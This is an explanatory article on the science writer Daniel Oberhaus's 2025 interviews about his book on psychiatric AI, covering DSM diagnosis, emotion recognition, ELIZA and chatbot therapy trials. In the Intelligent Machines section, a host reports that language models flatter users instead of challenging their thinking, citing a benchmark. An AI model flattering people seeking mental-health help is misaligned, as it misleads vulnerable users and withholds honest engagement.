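# Daniel Oberhaus's interviews and talks on "The Silicon Shrink"

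## The book, its author and the 2025 appearances

Daniel Oberhaus is a science writer in Brooklyn, New York, and the author of *The Silicon Shrink: How Artificial Intelligence Made the World an Asylum*, which MIT Press published on 4 February 2025. The book is about psychiatric AI, software that uses machine learning to detect, diagnose, monitor or treat mental disorders. Oberhaus argues that psychiatrists understand these disorders too poorly for anyone to automate their diagnosis and treatment. He made that case on at least four podcasts and one festival panel during 2025. Two of the podcast interviews have full transcripts.

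Oberhaus came to the subject as a technology reporter. His speaker biography for the Bay Area Book Festival (2025) lists a staff job at the magazine WIRED, a first book, *Extraterrestrial Languages*, about the art, science and philosophy of interstellar communication, and HAUS, a communications agency he founded for "deep tech" companies. In *The Silicon Shrink*, her review of the book for the art and science journal Leonardo, Hannah Drayson (2025) writes that energy and space travel interested him most at WIRED. But the job also let him closely observe the boom in digital mental health start-ups. Both he and his publisher trace *The Silicon Shrink* to his sister's suicide.

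Oberhaus has reported on psychiatry rather than practised it, so his claims about the field are only as reliable as the research and the people he cites. His career also includes HAUS, which does brand marketing for start-ups, so he is unlikely to be hostile to new technology. In SecureTalk's *AI Therapy* (2025), a February podcast interview, he told the host that he loves AI and is "actually rooting for" it to succeed in psychiatry.

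### What the book argues

That host, Justin Beals, at first wondered whether the title meant the book was about Silicon Valley getting smaller. Oberhaus explained that the title plays on "shrink", the slightly rude word for a psychiatrist, and described the book as partly an exploration and partly a warning bell.

In *The Silicon Shrink* (2025), Oberhaus warns about psychiatric AI, according to MIT Press's description of the book. The makers of these systems promise to detect disorders with superhuman accuracy, provide affordable therapy to people who can't get it, and even invent new drugs. But Oberhaus writes that there is "vanishingly little evidence" that most of the systems improve patient outcomes. He attributes the risk less to technical shortcomings than to flawed psychiatric models of mental disorder, which software applies at a scale no clinic could reach. If he is right, a better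 algorithm would not solve the problem, and might even make it worse by sorting more people into the wrong categories faster.

The categories come mostly from the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook, which defines disorders by their symptoms. Oberhaus says psychiatrists rely on symptoms because they have no undisputed biomarker (a measurable biological sign of disease) for any disorder they treat.

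An unsigned notice, Kirkus Reviews' *The Silicon Shrink*, cites the book's figures of 227 ways to qualify for a diagnosis of depression and more than 600,000 symptom combinations that could yield one of post-traumatic stress disorder. The DSM lists nine symptoms of major depression and requires at least five, including low mood or loss of interest. There are 256 ways to choose five or more of the nine, and 29 of these include neither low mood nor loss of interest, which leaves 227. Two people can therefore receive the same diagnosis with only one symptom in common, which complicates training a machine to recognise "depression" as one thing. The count of 227 covers every combination the rules permit, but some may hardly ever occur in a clinic.

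Drayson describes a book in two halves. The early chapters follow psychiatry and AI from the years after the Second World War, when the two fields developed in close contact. These chapters cover ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot by the MIT professor Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a therapist by turning the user's statements back into questions, and PARRY, a simulated paranoid patient by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby. The later chapters cover current tools such as emotion recognition and behavioural tracking, research at Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and leaks of patients' data. One chapter recommends better rules and practices. Oberhaus warns of a "psychiatric surveillance economy", in which companies collect everyday behavioural data in bulk to infer people's mental states, and he compares the result to an asylum that holds people without healing them.

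Oberhaus also often refers to cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) and the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). CBT is a structured talking therapy that teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour, and he says most therapy chatbots follow its methods. HIPAA is the US law that limits how health providers and their partners use and share patient data.

Both reviewers liked the book. The Kirkus Reviews critic called it an "eye-opening exposé". Drayson found it a very useful primer but thought Oberhaus could have pushed his argument further. She would have liked more about how people use technology for purposes its inventors did not foresee, and about what other forms psychiatric AI might take as a result. Weizenbaum, for example, never meant ELIZA to be a therapist, and he was astonished when users confided in a program they knew to be a machine.

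The reviewers also agree that Oberhaus does not write off psychiatric AI, despite what the subtitle might suggest. The Kirkus critic notes that he leaves open a good use for it in future, and Drayson points to his examples of studies in which smartphone data showed promise for detecting depression. He wavers in the same way when he speaks. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 822 transcript* (2025), the record of a June podcast, he gave his thesis as "we don't understand mental disorders well enough to automate them at scale", and concluded that we "shouldn't be using AI in psychiatry, writ large". Half an hour later he insisted that he did not think people should stop using such tools, any more than he would tell someone to stop taking pills a psychiatrist had prescribed. The statements are consistent if the first is about what companies and clinics roll out and the second is about what a person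 chooses to do alone, though he never drew that distinction so plainly.

### Swipe psychiatry, or swipe psychology

Sources differ on Oberhaus's own term for diagnosis and treatment through phones and apps. MIT Press gives it as "swipe psychology", while Drayson writes of "what Oberhaus calls 'swipe psychiatry'".

Oberhaus's term is very probably "swipe psychiatry", as she reports it. She had read the book closely enough to summarise it chapter by chapter, while "swipe psychology" appears in promotional copy. The episode notes for New Books Network's *Daniel Oberhaus, "The Silicon Shrink"* (2025), an interview released on publication day, repeat that copy almost word for word, so they are not independent evidence for "swipe psychology". "Psychiatry" also suits the book's argument, which is about a branch of medicine and its diagnoses. He used neither term in the two full interviews, from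 February and June, so they don't settle which one he says aloud.

As Drayson explains it, a phone produces data as a by-product when a person scrolls, types and taps. The data includes things most people would never think of as medical information, such as the speed of the scrolling and typing. Software infers an emotional state from the data, a technique that researchers call digital phenotyping. It then changes what the person sees on the platform, so that the content of the feed becomes the treatment.

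The last step worries Oberhaus most, and he explains why using the "extended phenotype", a concept from the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins. It holds that the effects of an organism's genes reach beyond its body into the things it builds, such as a beaver's dam. According to Drayson, Oberhaus reasons that organisms that modify their surroundings end up modifying themselves, and that digital platforms are now part of people's surroundings. Whoever controls the platforms would then have some power to change the people on them. Drayson reports two possible outcomes from the book and the literature it draws on. At best, digital phenotyping is "vapourware", a product that never really arrives, and at worst it is a bridge to "soft totalitarianism". Which is more likely depends on whether the inference step works, because a platform can't reliably adjust its feed to a user's mood if typing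 speed reveals little about that mood.

According to the publisher's description of Oberhaus's book, this way of diagnosing and treating people is quickly becoming the dominant one. That broad claim seems at odds with his own remark to SecureTalk that psychiatry is "a bit of a laggard" among medical fields in its clinical use of AI. It makes more sense if it refers to use outside the clinic, on phones and platforms whose users may never have met a psychiatrist.

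### Publishers before and after ChatGPT

Oberhaus often recounts how hard it was to sell the book to publishers. He told Beals that he started writing it in 2018 and that most publishers turned it down because they thought the subject would interest few people outside academia. He admitted that warning that the world was about to become an AI-monitored asylum might have sounded "a little bit crackpot" at the time. The topic drew a wider audience after ChatGPT came out and people began using it as a therapist.

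The June version, in the TWiT transcript, has more detail and a different year. His agent began pitching the book in 2019 and got it in front of "all the big four publishers", who found the idea intriguing but niche and advised him to "save it for the university campuses". The two dates need not conflict, since an author can start work one year and have an agent pitch the proposal the next. In the February version he did not separate the writing from the rejections.

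Jacob Ward, a technology journalist and one of the hosts in June, recognised the story at once. He said his own book about AI, *The Loop*, had the same timing, and that "AI" was kept off the cover for fear of looking too nerdy. His account gives some support to Oberhaus's recollection of the mood among publishers. The book came out with a university press, MIT Press, rather than a large publisher. Oberhaus did not say in either interview when MIT Press took it on, so it is unclear how much the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 helped the manuscript. His evidence for the new interest, in June, was a barber who had discovered ChatGPT and now used it for therapy almost daily, which tells us something about readers but not about how the book got its contract.

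### Where he spoke in 2025

The first known interview, with Miranda Melcher for the New Books Network, lasted an hour. Melcher researches how armies reintegrate after civil wars, and the network's listeners are largely academic. The same recording appeared on the network's psychology and medicine channels and on New Books in Public Health, so the three listings can look like three interviews.

Oberhaus's one known panel was the Bay Area Book Festival's *Problematic Reports from the Frontlines of Tech* (2025), which the programme lists for Sunday 1 June, 3:30 to 4:30 p.m., in Berkeley. He roughly confirmed the date on Wednesday 4 June, when he mentioned having been at a book festival the weekend before. The other panellists were the journalist Alexis Madrigal, the former Facebook lawyer Bärí Williams and the writer Omar Zahzah, whose books deal respectively with Oakland, Black women in the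 technology industry and the censorship of Palestinian activism. Psychiatric AI was one of several grievances discussed, and an hour divided among four authors cannot have left much time for it.

The remaining podcast episode is listed on Audible as *The Silicon Shrink*. Its unnamed host promises a "rapid-fire discussion" of chatbots, surveillance and digital phenotypes. The listing has no show title or date, so the show remains unidentified. The first-person blurb and quick format suggest that this recording is separate from Melcher's hour-long one.

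| Appearance | Date | Host | Audience | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Books Network | 4 February 2025 | Miranda Melcher | Academic listeners | Description only |
| SecureTalk | 25 February 2025 | Justin Beals | Security and software professionals | Full transcript |
| Bay Area Book Festival | 1 June 2025 | Khari Johnson (moderator) | Festival-goers in Berkeley | Description only |
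| Intelligent Machines, on TWiT | 4 June 2025 (recorded) | Leo Laporte, Paris Martineau, Jacob Ward | General technology listeners | Full transcript and a written summary |
| Episode on Audible | Not given | Not named | Not stated | Description only |

The two transcripts are the evidence for what Oberhaus said, since descriptions written by a publisher, a festival or a host can't fairly be quoted as his words.

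The conversations are rather different. Beals runs Strike Graph, a company that helps other firms through security audits, and once built a hiring app that used machine learning. He largely agreed with Oberhaus and encouraged him to discuss technical matters. Laporte, who led the June interview, kept asking whether an AI therapist isn't better than none, and described a family member with bipolar disorder who gets a lot out of talking to a chatbot. Martineau had worked with Oberhaus at WIRED. Ward was openly enthusiastic about the book. Oberhaus had to defend himself more in June, and made most of his concessions to the other side in that interview.

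Both transcripts contain errors. Each misspells Woebot, a well-known therapy chatbot, as "Wobot", and the SecureTalk transcript turns PARRY into "Perry". Those misspellings are harmless, but the June transcript is riskier to rely on. TWiT generated it with AI and warns that it may not be word for word, and it sometimes names the wrong speaker. In one place, Laporte asks whether an AI shrink isn't better than nothing at all, and the transcript then repeats the question under Oberhaus's name, so he appears to make the argument he had come to answer. TWiT's separate summary does give his central sentence about automating mental disorders in the same words as the transcript.

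## The SecureTalk interview: why he says psychiatry is not ready for AI

In his SecureTalk interview with Justin Beals, whose listeners build and secure software, Oberhaus said, "It's psychiatry that has the crisis, not artificial intelligence." Biased training data and the other familiar problems of machine learning affect AI in every field, including psychiatry. He thinks the problem specific to psychiatry is that nobody can say with confidence what the software should look for.

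His argument starts from the lack of biomarkers. Without them, the DSM grouped symptoms so that different clinicians would give the same patient the same label. But clinicians can agree on a label that doesn't correspond to a real disease, and software that learns from the labels has the same weakness. Most of this is sound, though some of the history he told needs correcting.

### Diagnosis without a test

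Above all, Oberhaus hoped readers of the book would remember this gap. He compared psychiatrists to a doctor who treats flu by bringing down the fever. The patient feels better, but the virus is still there, and in psychiatry nobody has found the equivalent of the virus.

Leading psychiatrists concede most of this. David Kupfer chaired the task force for the manual's fifth edition, DSM-5, published in May 2013. Two weeks before publication, Kupfer (2013) admitted in *Chair of DSM-5 Task Force Discusses Future of Mental Health Research* that his profession had been promising patients biomarkers for decades and was "still waiting" for them.

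They are still waiting. The American Psychiatric Association (APA) wants to include biological factors in the next edition of the DSM, according to its *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026). But its own subcommittee found no biomarker good enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis, with the recent exception of Alzheimer's disease. The psychiatrist Awais Aftab quotes that finding in *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (Psychiatry at the Margins, 2026). Neurologists also treat Alzheimer's, so Oberhaus's claim needs only a small correction.

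One candidate biomarker is C-reactive protein, a common blood marker of inflammation. About 27% of patients with depression have raised levels, and the subcommittee reported that these patients do better on certain other antidepressants than on the usual ones. However, *Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry* (Khalsa, Barch and colleagues, 2026) lists the protein among markers that looked promising in early studies but failed to replicate in larger trials. People whose genetic scores put them in the top tenth for schizophrenia risk have 2.3 times the odds of a diagnosis. This is interesting to researchers, but a doctor can't use it to determine whether a particular patient has the illness.

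### Agreement is not truth

Before DSM-III, the manual's third edition, a patient who saw two therapists might well have received two different diagnoses. DSM-III introduced symptom checklists to fix that. (Oberhaus placed DSM-III in the 1970s, but it appeared in 1980.) Researchers call a diagnosis reliable if different clinicians agree on it, and valid if it corresponds to a distinct condition. A diagnosis can be reliable without being valid, for example when doctors have all learned the same wrong rule.

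Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), drew the same distinction in *Transforming Diagnosis* (2013). He called the DSM "at best, a dictionary" and wrote that its strength was reliability and its weakness was a lack of validity. He compared its approach to sorting diseases elsewhere in medicine by the nature of the chest pain.

Oberhaus went further than Insel and told Beals that the DSM had failed even at reliability. He has a case for some common disorders. *Identifying transdiagnostic neurobiomarkers for precision major psychiatric disorders via machine learning* reports that in the field tests of DSM-5, clinicians' agreement on major depression and generalised anxiety disorder fell into ranges that researchers label questionable or unacceptable. But the results varied a lot between diagnoses, so his claim is too strong for the DSM as a whole.

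### Diseases made by committee

Oberhaus told two stories to show how loosely the diagnostic categories are tied to biology. In one, Vietnam veterans were suffering from what is now called post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Insurance would not cover their care because the condition had no name, so they lobbied until it got one in the DSM.

He is right that PTSD first appeared in DSM-III and that campaigning mattered. *The Epidemiology of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder and Alcohol Use Disorder* cites an early account that called its inclusion a "compromise" for veterans' groups and their supporters, at a time when some people doubted that the condition existed. But he left out a good deal. *PTSD and the War of Words* recounts that the first DSM listed "gross stress reaction" in 1952 and that the second edition omitted it in 1968. *The Traumatic Event in the Age of PTSD* notes that Holocaust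 survivors campaigned as well. There was also research behind the diagnosis. *Development of the new CPTSD diagnosis for ICD-11* credits the work of Mardi Horowitz, who described "stress response syndromes" in clinical detail and studied them at length, as much as the lobbying.

The other story was about homosexuality, which Oberhaus said had counted as a mental disease until the gay rights lobby got it removed in DSM-III. He had the date wrong, as the APA's trustees voted to remove it from the second edition in December 1973. *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) explains that 58% of the 10,000 members who voted in a referendum upheld the decision. DSM-III contained a successor diagnosis, "ego-dystonic homosexuality", which the APA kept until 1987.

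Drescher agrees with Oberhaus that activism was the most important catalyst. But the activists also brought research to the APA's attention, and by then there was a fair amount of it. In the 1950s the psychologist Evelyn Hooker had compared the test results of 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients, and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men.

Oberhaus thought it "crazy" that lobbying could settle whether something is a mental disorder, since nobody could lobby cancer out of existence. Drescher answers that astronomers voted in 2006 on whether Pluto was a planet. The comparison is limited, because the vote did not change Pluto, while a vote on a mental disorder can decide whether a person counts as ill.

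Still, a diagnosis with a political history may be a good one. Aftab cites PTSD as a comparatively well-founded category. He also describes schizophrenia and disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a newer diagnosis given to very irritable children, as "continents apart in terms of validation". If diagnoses do differ this much, Oberhaus's argument should count heavily against software that detects some disorders and much less against software that detects others. Oberhaus didn't discuss that possibility with Beals.

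### What the NIMH decided in 2013

Oberhaus overstated the NIMH's 2013 change when he told Beals that it stopped allowing researchers to base their projects on DSM criteria. Insel announced that the institute would be "re-orienting its research away from DSM categories" and would support studies that cut across them. For example, a trial might enrol every patient in a mood clinic instead of only those who met the criteria for major depression. Insel wanted to gather data for a new classification through a framework called Research Domain Criteria.

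Oberhaus's version is close to the headlines of the time. Scientific American's *Psychiatry in Crisis!* announced that Insel had rejected psychiatry's "Bible" and replaced it with nothing. But that same month, Insel and Lieberman, the APA's president-elect, insisted in a joint statement, *DSM-5 and RDoC*, that the NIMH "has not changed its position on DSM-5". Sarah Morris, an NIMH official, later said that "we never stopped funding research that was focused on DSM disorders" (DeWeerdt, 2018, *U.S. institute maintains support for diagnoses based on biology*).

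The grant data support her. *Research Domain Criteria in NIMH Grants Characterized Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) used a language model to classify 8,897 projects that the NIMH funded between 2003 and 2023. Only about 20% were studies across diagnoses. That share was growing by roughly one percentage point a year. The average also includes a decade before Insel's announcement, so the policy may have had some effect, but it was certainly not a ban. Oberhaus also called Insel the institute's most recent director, but Insel left in 2015 and Joshua Gordon succeeded him.

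These slips don't weaken Oberhaus's argument much. It relies on the fact that the head of the world's largest funder of mental health research publicly wrote that DSM diagnoses lack validity.

### The cat and the answer key

His best illustration for a technical audience was a cat recogniser. Anyone can see whether the model has correctly told a cat from a dog, and if someone disputes the answer, Oberhaus joked, he can get the animal's DNA. The developer can therefore count the model's mistakes and report that it is right, say, 98% of the time. The developer can't do this when the model's output is "depression" because, Oberhaus said, psychiatrists "can't actually define the cat". He said that ten psychiatrists asked to check the output would give eleven different answers.

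In psychiatry, an accuracy score measures how often a tool matches clinicians' diagnoses, which can themselves be wrong. In an invented example, which comes from neither Oberhaus nor any study, two clinicians each judge correctly whether a patient has a disorder 80% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. They would agree on only 68% of patients, because both would be right in 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong in 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

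Scoring two models against one clinician's diagnoses can give the worse model the better score. A flawless model would match the clinician on 800 patients and appear to be 80% accurate. A model that had learned to copy the clinician, mistakes included, would score 100% while misdiagnosing 200 people.

Developers can improve the key by asking more clinicians. In this example, a majority vote of three would be right about 90% of the time. But voting only cancels out independent mistakes, and clinicians who trained on the same manual probably make some of the same ones. The example also assumes, in psychiatry's favor, that there is a fact of the matter about who has the disorder, which Oberhaus doubts for many diagnoses.

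Software could achieve what DSM-III set out to do. A program that applies one fixed rule to everyone is perfectly consistent, so it would make diagnosis more reliable without making it more valid. That consistency might also make the results look more scientific than they are.

Oberhaus worries about this because of its scale. A clinician used to see a patient for an hour a week and knew little about the time in between. Phones can now collect data during that time, and companies such as Mindstrong, which Insel co-founded, have tried to infer mental health from it. Oberhaus accepts that the measurements keep getting better. But he said "we don't know what we're measuring" and compared the exercise to defining ghosts so that people are bound to find them.

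### Reading emotions from faces

Oberhaus gave the example of emotion recognition, which companies had already tried to sell. The idea was that if a camera could read emotions from a face, a psychiatrist could use them as clues to a disorder.

Oberhaus traced the idea to an experiment in Papua New Guinea. He didn't name the researcher, but he clearly meant the American psychologist Paul Ekman. In Oberhaus's telling, Ekman showed photographs of faces to people who had had almost no contact with the outside world and asked what emotion each face expressed. Their answers matched Americans' answers, but they had only about five emotions to choose from.

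In the best-known version, which Ekman published with Wallace Friesen in 1971, members of the Fore people heard a very short story, such as one about a man whose friends have come to visit, and pointed to the face that fitted it. Adults chose from three photographs and children from two. They mostly picked the face that Ekman and Friesen expected, though they had trouble telling fear from surprise.

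Oberhaus's objection applies to both procedures. A participant who guesses among three photographs will pick the expected one a third of the time, or half the time after ruling one out. Someone who reads a scowl as concentration cannot say so. Participants agree with one another less when they can answer in their own words.

According to Oberhaus, this work produced a standard index of expressions, which developers used in early face-recognition projects, many of them government-funded. Here again, a model can score well by reproducing what the labellers thought. Psychiatric use adds another uncertain step, which is inferring the disorder from the emotion. Beals quoted a British researcher from the book who compared emotion recognition to measuring an object's mass in metres.

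Oberhaus urged listeners to read a large "meta-study" from about five years earlier, which he said had gone through basically every study and found that the technology doesn't work. He probably meant a 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues. They concluded, more narrowly, that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary so much between cultures, situations and individuals that a face alone is a poor guide to someone's feelings. They mainly reviewed evidence about faces, not trials of psychiatric software. Their conclusion still counts against the software, because an algorithm can't extract information that a face doesn't contain.

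Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the emotion-reading features of its face-analysis service. In February 2025, the month of the interview, a European Union ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools took effect. The ban exempts medical uses, so it does not cover the psychiatric applications Oberhaus was complaining about.

### Weizenbaum's fear and Colby's hope

People were dreaming of machine psychiatry in the 1960s, Oberhaus told Beals, and two of the pioneers wanted opposite things from it.

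Joseph Weizenbaum gave ELIZA a therapist's manner because it let the program hold a conversation without any real-world knowledge. ELIZA needed only a keyword from the user's sentence to build a reply, and if it found none, it replied with something like "please go on". It disturbed him that users confided in it so readily. He came to argue that nobody should automate work that requires compassion, and he wrote that even brief use of the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", according to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*.

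The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, a friend of his from Stanford, was delighted by the same program. Colby had worked at a large state hospital where patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month, and he thought software might reach them. He had also been a psychoanalyst but, according to Oberhaus, left the field because it lacked scientific rigour. Colby built PARRY, a simulated paranoid patient, to study mental disorder. He thought that if psychiatrists understood psychosis, they should in principle be able to model it on a machine.

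Both programs were part of the first public demonstration of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Vint Cerf, who helped design the internet's protocols, told Oberhaus that he once connected the two programs for fun. Oberhaus printed the programs' conversation in the book and described it to Beals as nonsense.

Colby's idea shares a weakness with modern classifiers. A program can produce paranoid-sounding replies without teaching anyone what causes paranoia, and a classifier can reproduce psychiatrists' diagnoses without showing that the diagnoses are sound.

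Oberhaus spoke of Colby with some sympathy, as someone honestly trying to bring science to a field that badly needed it. His own position is closer to Colby's than to Weizenbaum's. Weizenbaum objected to machine therapy in principle, so better results would probably not have changed his mind. Oberhaus objects that the technology Colby wanted has arrived without the results, and good evidence could answer that objection.

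### Are patients doing worse?

Oberhaus also claimed more broadly that psychiatry is the only field of medicine in which patient outcomes have worsened markedly over the past few decades. As evidence, he said that suicide rates, youth depression and overdose deaths had all reached record highs "last year", which would be 2024.

He had the year wrong for overdoses. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated about 80,000 overdose deaths in 2024, down from roughly 110,000 in 2023. The US suicide rate did rise for most of the first two decades of this century and was still close to its recent peak in 2023, but it was higher in the 1930s. These figures cover the whole population, including many people who never saw a psychiatrist, and overdose deaths depend heavily on which drugs are in circulation. They are evidence that a great many people are in trouble, but not that psychiatric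 treatment has got worse.

Youth depression is an especially awkward example for him to cite, because moments earlier he had told Beals that he suspected the rise in mental disorders was due to how psychiatrists define them. If he is right, the rise is weak evidence that treatment is failing.

He cited the figures to explain why psychiatrists might welcome AI too eagerly. He argued that a field in crisis will listen to anyone with a "magic bullet", and listed lobotomy, electric shock therapy and drugs as earlier examples. The list is uneven, because psychiatrists still use electroconvulsive therapy, which often works well for severe depression. But his warning is reasonable and doesn't depend on the statistics.

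### Prediction without a definition

A reader could accept nearly everything Oberhaus says about the DSM and still disagree with him about AI. A model could predict who will improve on a particular drug, or who will be in hospital within a year, instead of diagnosing depression. The developer could then check those predictions against what happened, without having to define depression.

Dan Shipper, who co-founded the media company Every, made this argument to Aftab in Every's *How AI Can Help Fix Our Brains*. Shipper has obsessive compulsive disorder (OCD), and it took him ten years to find out. He compared psychiatry to early research on character recognition. Programmers tried to write rules for what makes a letter an A, and failed. Neural networks later succeeded by learning from examples. He argued that psychiatrists should do the same, by collecting enormous data sets and predicting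 outcomes even where they have no theory.

The comparison has limits because people already agree about which letters are As, and Oberhaus says there is no such agreement about mental disorders. Shipper's proposal avoids this problem only if the model predicts something that people can check later. A hospital admission is easy to check because it is on record, but "improvement" usually means a lower score on a symptom questionnaire, which brings back some of the same uncertainty.

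Aftab replied that researchers had been trying this for a while. Some had reported predicting suicide with 90% accuracy or more in certain samples, but the models did much worse on data from elsewhere. Shipper thought more data and larger models would fix this, as they had for text and images. Aftab agreed that they might and remained optimistic, but he was still waiting for results clinicians could use.

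The 2026 literature partly supports both men. According to *Prognostic Biomarkers and Precision Psychiatry*, the most reasonable clinical use of biomarkers at present is to forecast the course of an illness, not to diagnose it, though even that is at a preliminary stage. Khalsa and colleagues see promise in using brain-wave recordings to predict who will respond to a treatment. They also warn that AI methods can overfit, or learn the quirks of one data set, and call for tests on new patients.

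Their main success story is from Alzheimer's disease, where doctors confirm that a patient has amyloid plaques in the brain before prescribing drugs that target them. Psychiatrists mostly lack such a biological target, so the example supports Oberhaus's view that understanding should come first at least as much as it supports Shipper's.

Aftab also defends the existing labels as useful in practice. He doesn't think OCD is one thing in the brain, and he says its boundaries with anxiety and depression are fuzzy. But a patient with the right label can get exposure and response prevention, a therapy that works for OCD, and often needs different doses of medication.

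Oberhaus's own test for psychiatric AI is compatible with this reply. He told Beals that the important questions were whether it works, is safe and is better than what patients already have. He answered all of them with "I don't know", followed by "probably not". Researchers could find out through trials, without first settling what depression is. They have already done so for CBT, which has no biomarker behind it either. In the same interview, Oberhaus praised CBT as one of the most successful therapies ever for patient outcomes.

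## The Intelligent Machines interview: chatbot therapy and mental-health monitoring

In June, three technology journalists interviewed Oberhaus and kept returning to chatbots. He told them that chatbot therapy is only a small part of a larger issue, and he spent much of the conversation on software that monitors people who never asked for treatment. He wanted data showing that both kinds of software work. Researchers now have some for chatbots but still very little for monitoring.

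### "Better than nothing"

When Leo Laporte asked whether an AI shrink isn't better than no shrink, Oberhaus first made the case for AI therapy. He said that about two-thirds of US counties have no practising psychiatrist. He may have been remembering a rural figure, since Holly Andrilla and colleagues found in 2018 that 65% of counties outside metropolitan areas had none. He added that stigma keeps other people away, and that friends of his in New York who could afford a therapist still couldn't get one. Laporte said he pays $235 an hour for therapy, and his co-host Paris Martineau said she pays a reduced rate of $250.

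Oberhaus also told a story that supports the case for chatbot therapy. At the book festival the weekend before, a woman had told him about her husband, who had long refused therapy. He tried ChatGPT, liked it, and is now open to seeing a human therapist.

Laporte pointed out that human therapists can be bad, or even dangerous, and Oberhaus agreed that doctors fall on a bell curve too. But Jacob Ward said that even poor therapists have some training in challenging a client's thinking, whereas language models flatter people. He cited a new benchmark that used thousands of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Ward also feared that cheap simulated therapists might eventually replace human ones entirely. Oberhaus said he was "not as worried about that".

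TWiT's *From ChatGPT to Woebot* reports that the family member with bipolar disorder whom Laporte mentioned was his daughter. Laporte said he would object to the chatbot if he thought it was dangerous, and Oberhaus didn't dispute that it helps her. Her experience is a reason not to dismiss chatbots, but it can't show that a chatbot is better than nothing, because she also sees a therapist and a psychiatrist.

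Near the end, Oberhaus said the argument from scarcity commits the politician's fallacy, a line from the British sitcom *Yes, Prime Minister*: "we must do something, this is something. Therefore, we must do this." A shortage of therapists shows that people need help, but not that a particular app provides it. The argument would hold if someone could show that the app works, but Oberhaus told the hosts that nobody could. When people say chatbots are better than nothing, he asks them to prove it, and "there's no data showing that".

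### Two studies he recalled from memory

Oberhaus did cite one study in favour of machine therapists. He said that in 2014 the University of Southern California and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had veterans talk to a therapist on a screen. According to him, the veterans who knew the therapist was a machine disclosed more and got more out of the therapy than those who believed a person was controlling it.

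He had the design roughly right, but the study involved no therapy and its participants were not a group of veterans. For *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist. Each had one screening interview with an animated woman who asked about topics such as sleep. After exclusions, 154 people remained, 77 of whom believed they were talking to a computer. Those 77 reported less fear of being judged than the others (an average score of 16.5, against 18.6) and made less effort to look good.

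Whether a person was really operating the avatar made no difference to either result. The benefit came from believing nobody was watching, so a human posing as a machine could have produced it too. Gratch and colleagues measured how comfortable people felt about disclosing, not how much they disclosed. But a related 2014 paper from the same group found that people did disclose more, so Oberhaus was right about that.

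The veterans may come from a later experiment. In *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) tested 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from Afghanistan. The Guard members reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to a virtual interviewer than on either the military's official form or an anonymous version of it. A second, larger sample that included former service members showed a difference in the same direction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. Getting people to admit symptoms is useful, particularly in the military, but neither experiment tested whether anyone got better.

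Oberhaus remembered the other study well. He had followed a link from a chatbot company's website, which promised massive benefits for depressed students, and found that the chatbot had merely beaten "a government pamphlet" in a two-week study of about 50 students. This was almost certainly the Woebot trial that Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile reported in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (2017). They randomly assigned 70 students to the chatbot or to an ebook on depression from the National Institute of Mental Health, and 58 completed the follow-up.

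The Woebot group finished with an average score of 11.1 on a 27-point depression questionnaire, and the ebook group with 13.7, an effect size of 0.44. Effect sizes express the gap between two groups in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Anxiety did not differ between the groups. Nearly a third of the ebook group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. Darcy had founded the company that made Woebot.

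The trial is now mostly of historical interest, because the 2017 Woebot followed a decision tree instead of composing its own replies and the company has since withdrawn the app. But Oberhaus told the hosts he was willing to believe that the chatbot worked better than the pamphlet. That would be a small piece of the evidence he said didn't exist, since a pamphlet is more than nothing.

### Better than a waiting list

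Better evidence had appeared ten weeks before the interview. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) announced the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI, published that day in NEJM AI. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau describe the trial, which enrolled 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks while the rest stayed on a waiting list.

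Fast Feed's *The first trial of generative AI therapy shows it might help* reports improvements of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. Those percentages measure how much Therabot's users changed from the start of the trial, and people on waiting lists tend to improve too. Over four weeks, depression scores fell by about six points with Therabot and by nearly three without it, so the chatbot accounts for only part of the drop. The difference between the groups is still large for the field, and the trial contradicts Oberhaus's claim that there were no data.

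Therabot was a research tool, though, and his barber was using ChatGPT. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested something much closer to what the barber was doing. For three weeks, 44 adults used a purpose-built therapy bot, 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 did neither. On one depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups improved more than the third group, with effect sizes of 0.47 and 0.44. On a second depression scale, and on anxiety and well-being, neither chatbot group had a statistically significant advantage over the third. The therapy bot did no better than ChatGPT. None of the participants was in psychiatric treatment, so the results may not apply to people who are more seriously ill.

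*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pooled 29 randomised trials with 5,686 participants. By the end of treatment, the chatbots had a medium effect on depression (0.55) and a small one on anxiety (0.26). At follow-up, the effect on depression had shrunk to 0.32, and the effect on anxiety was no longer statistically significant. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as low or very low. Most participants knew which treatment they were getting, and the results varied a lot between trials.

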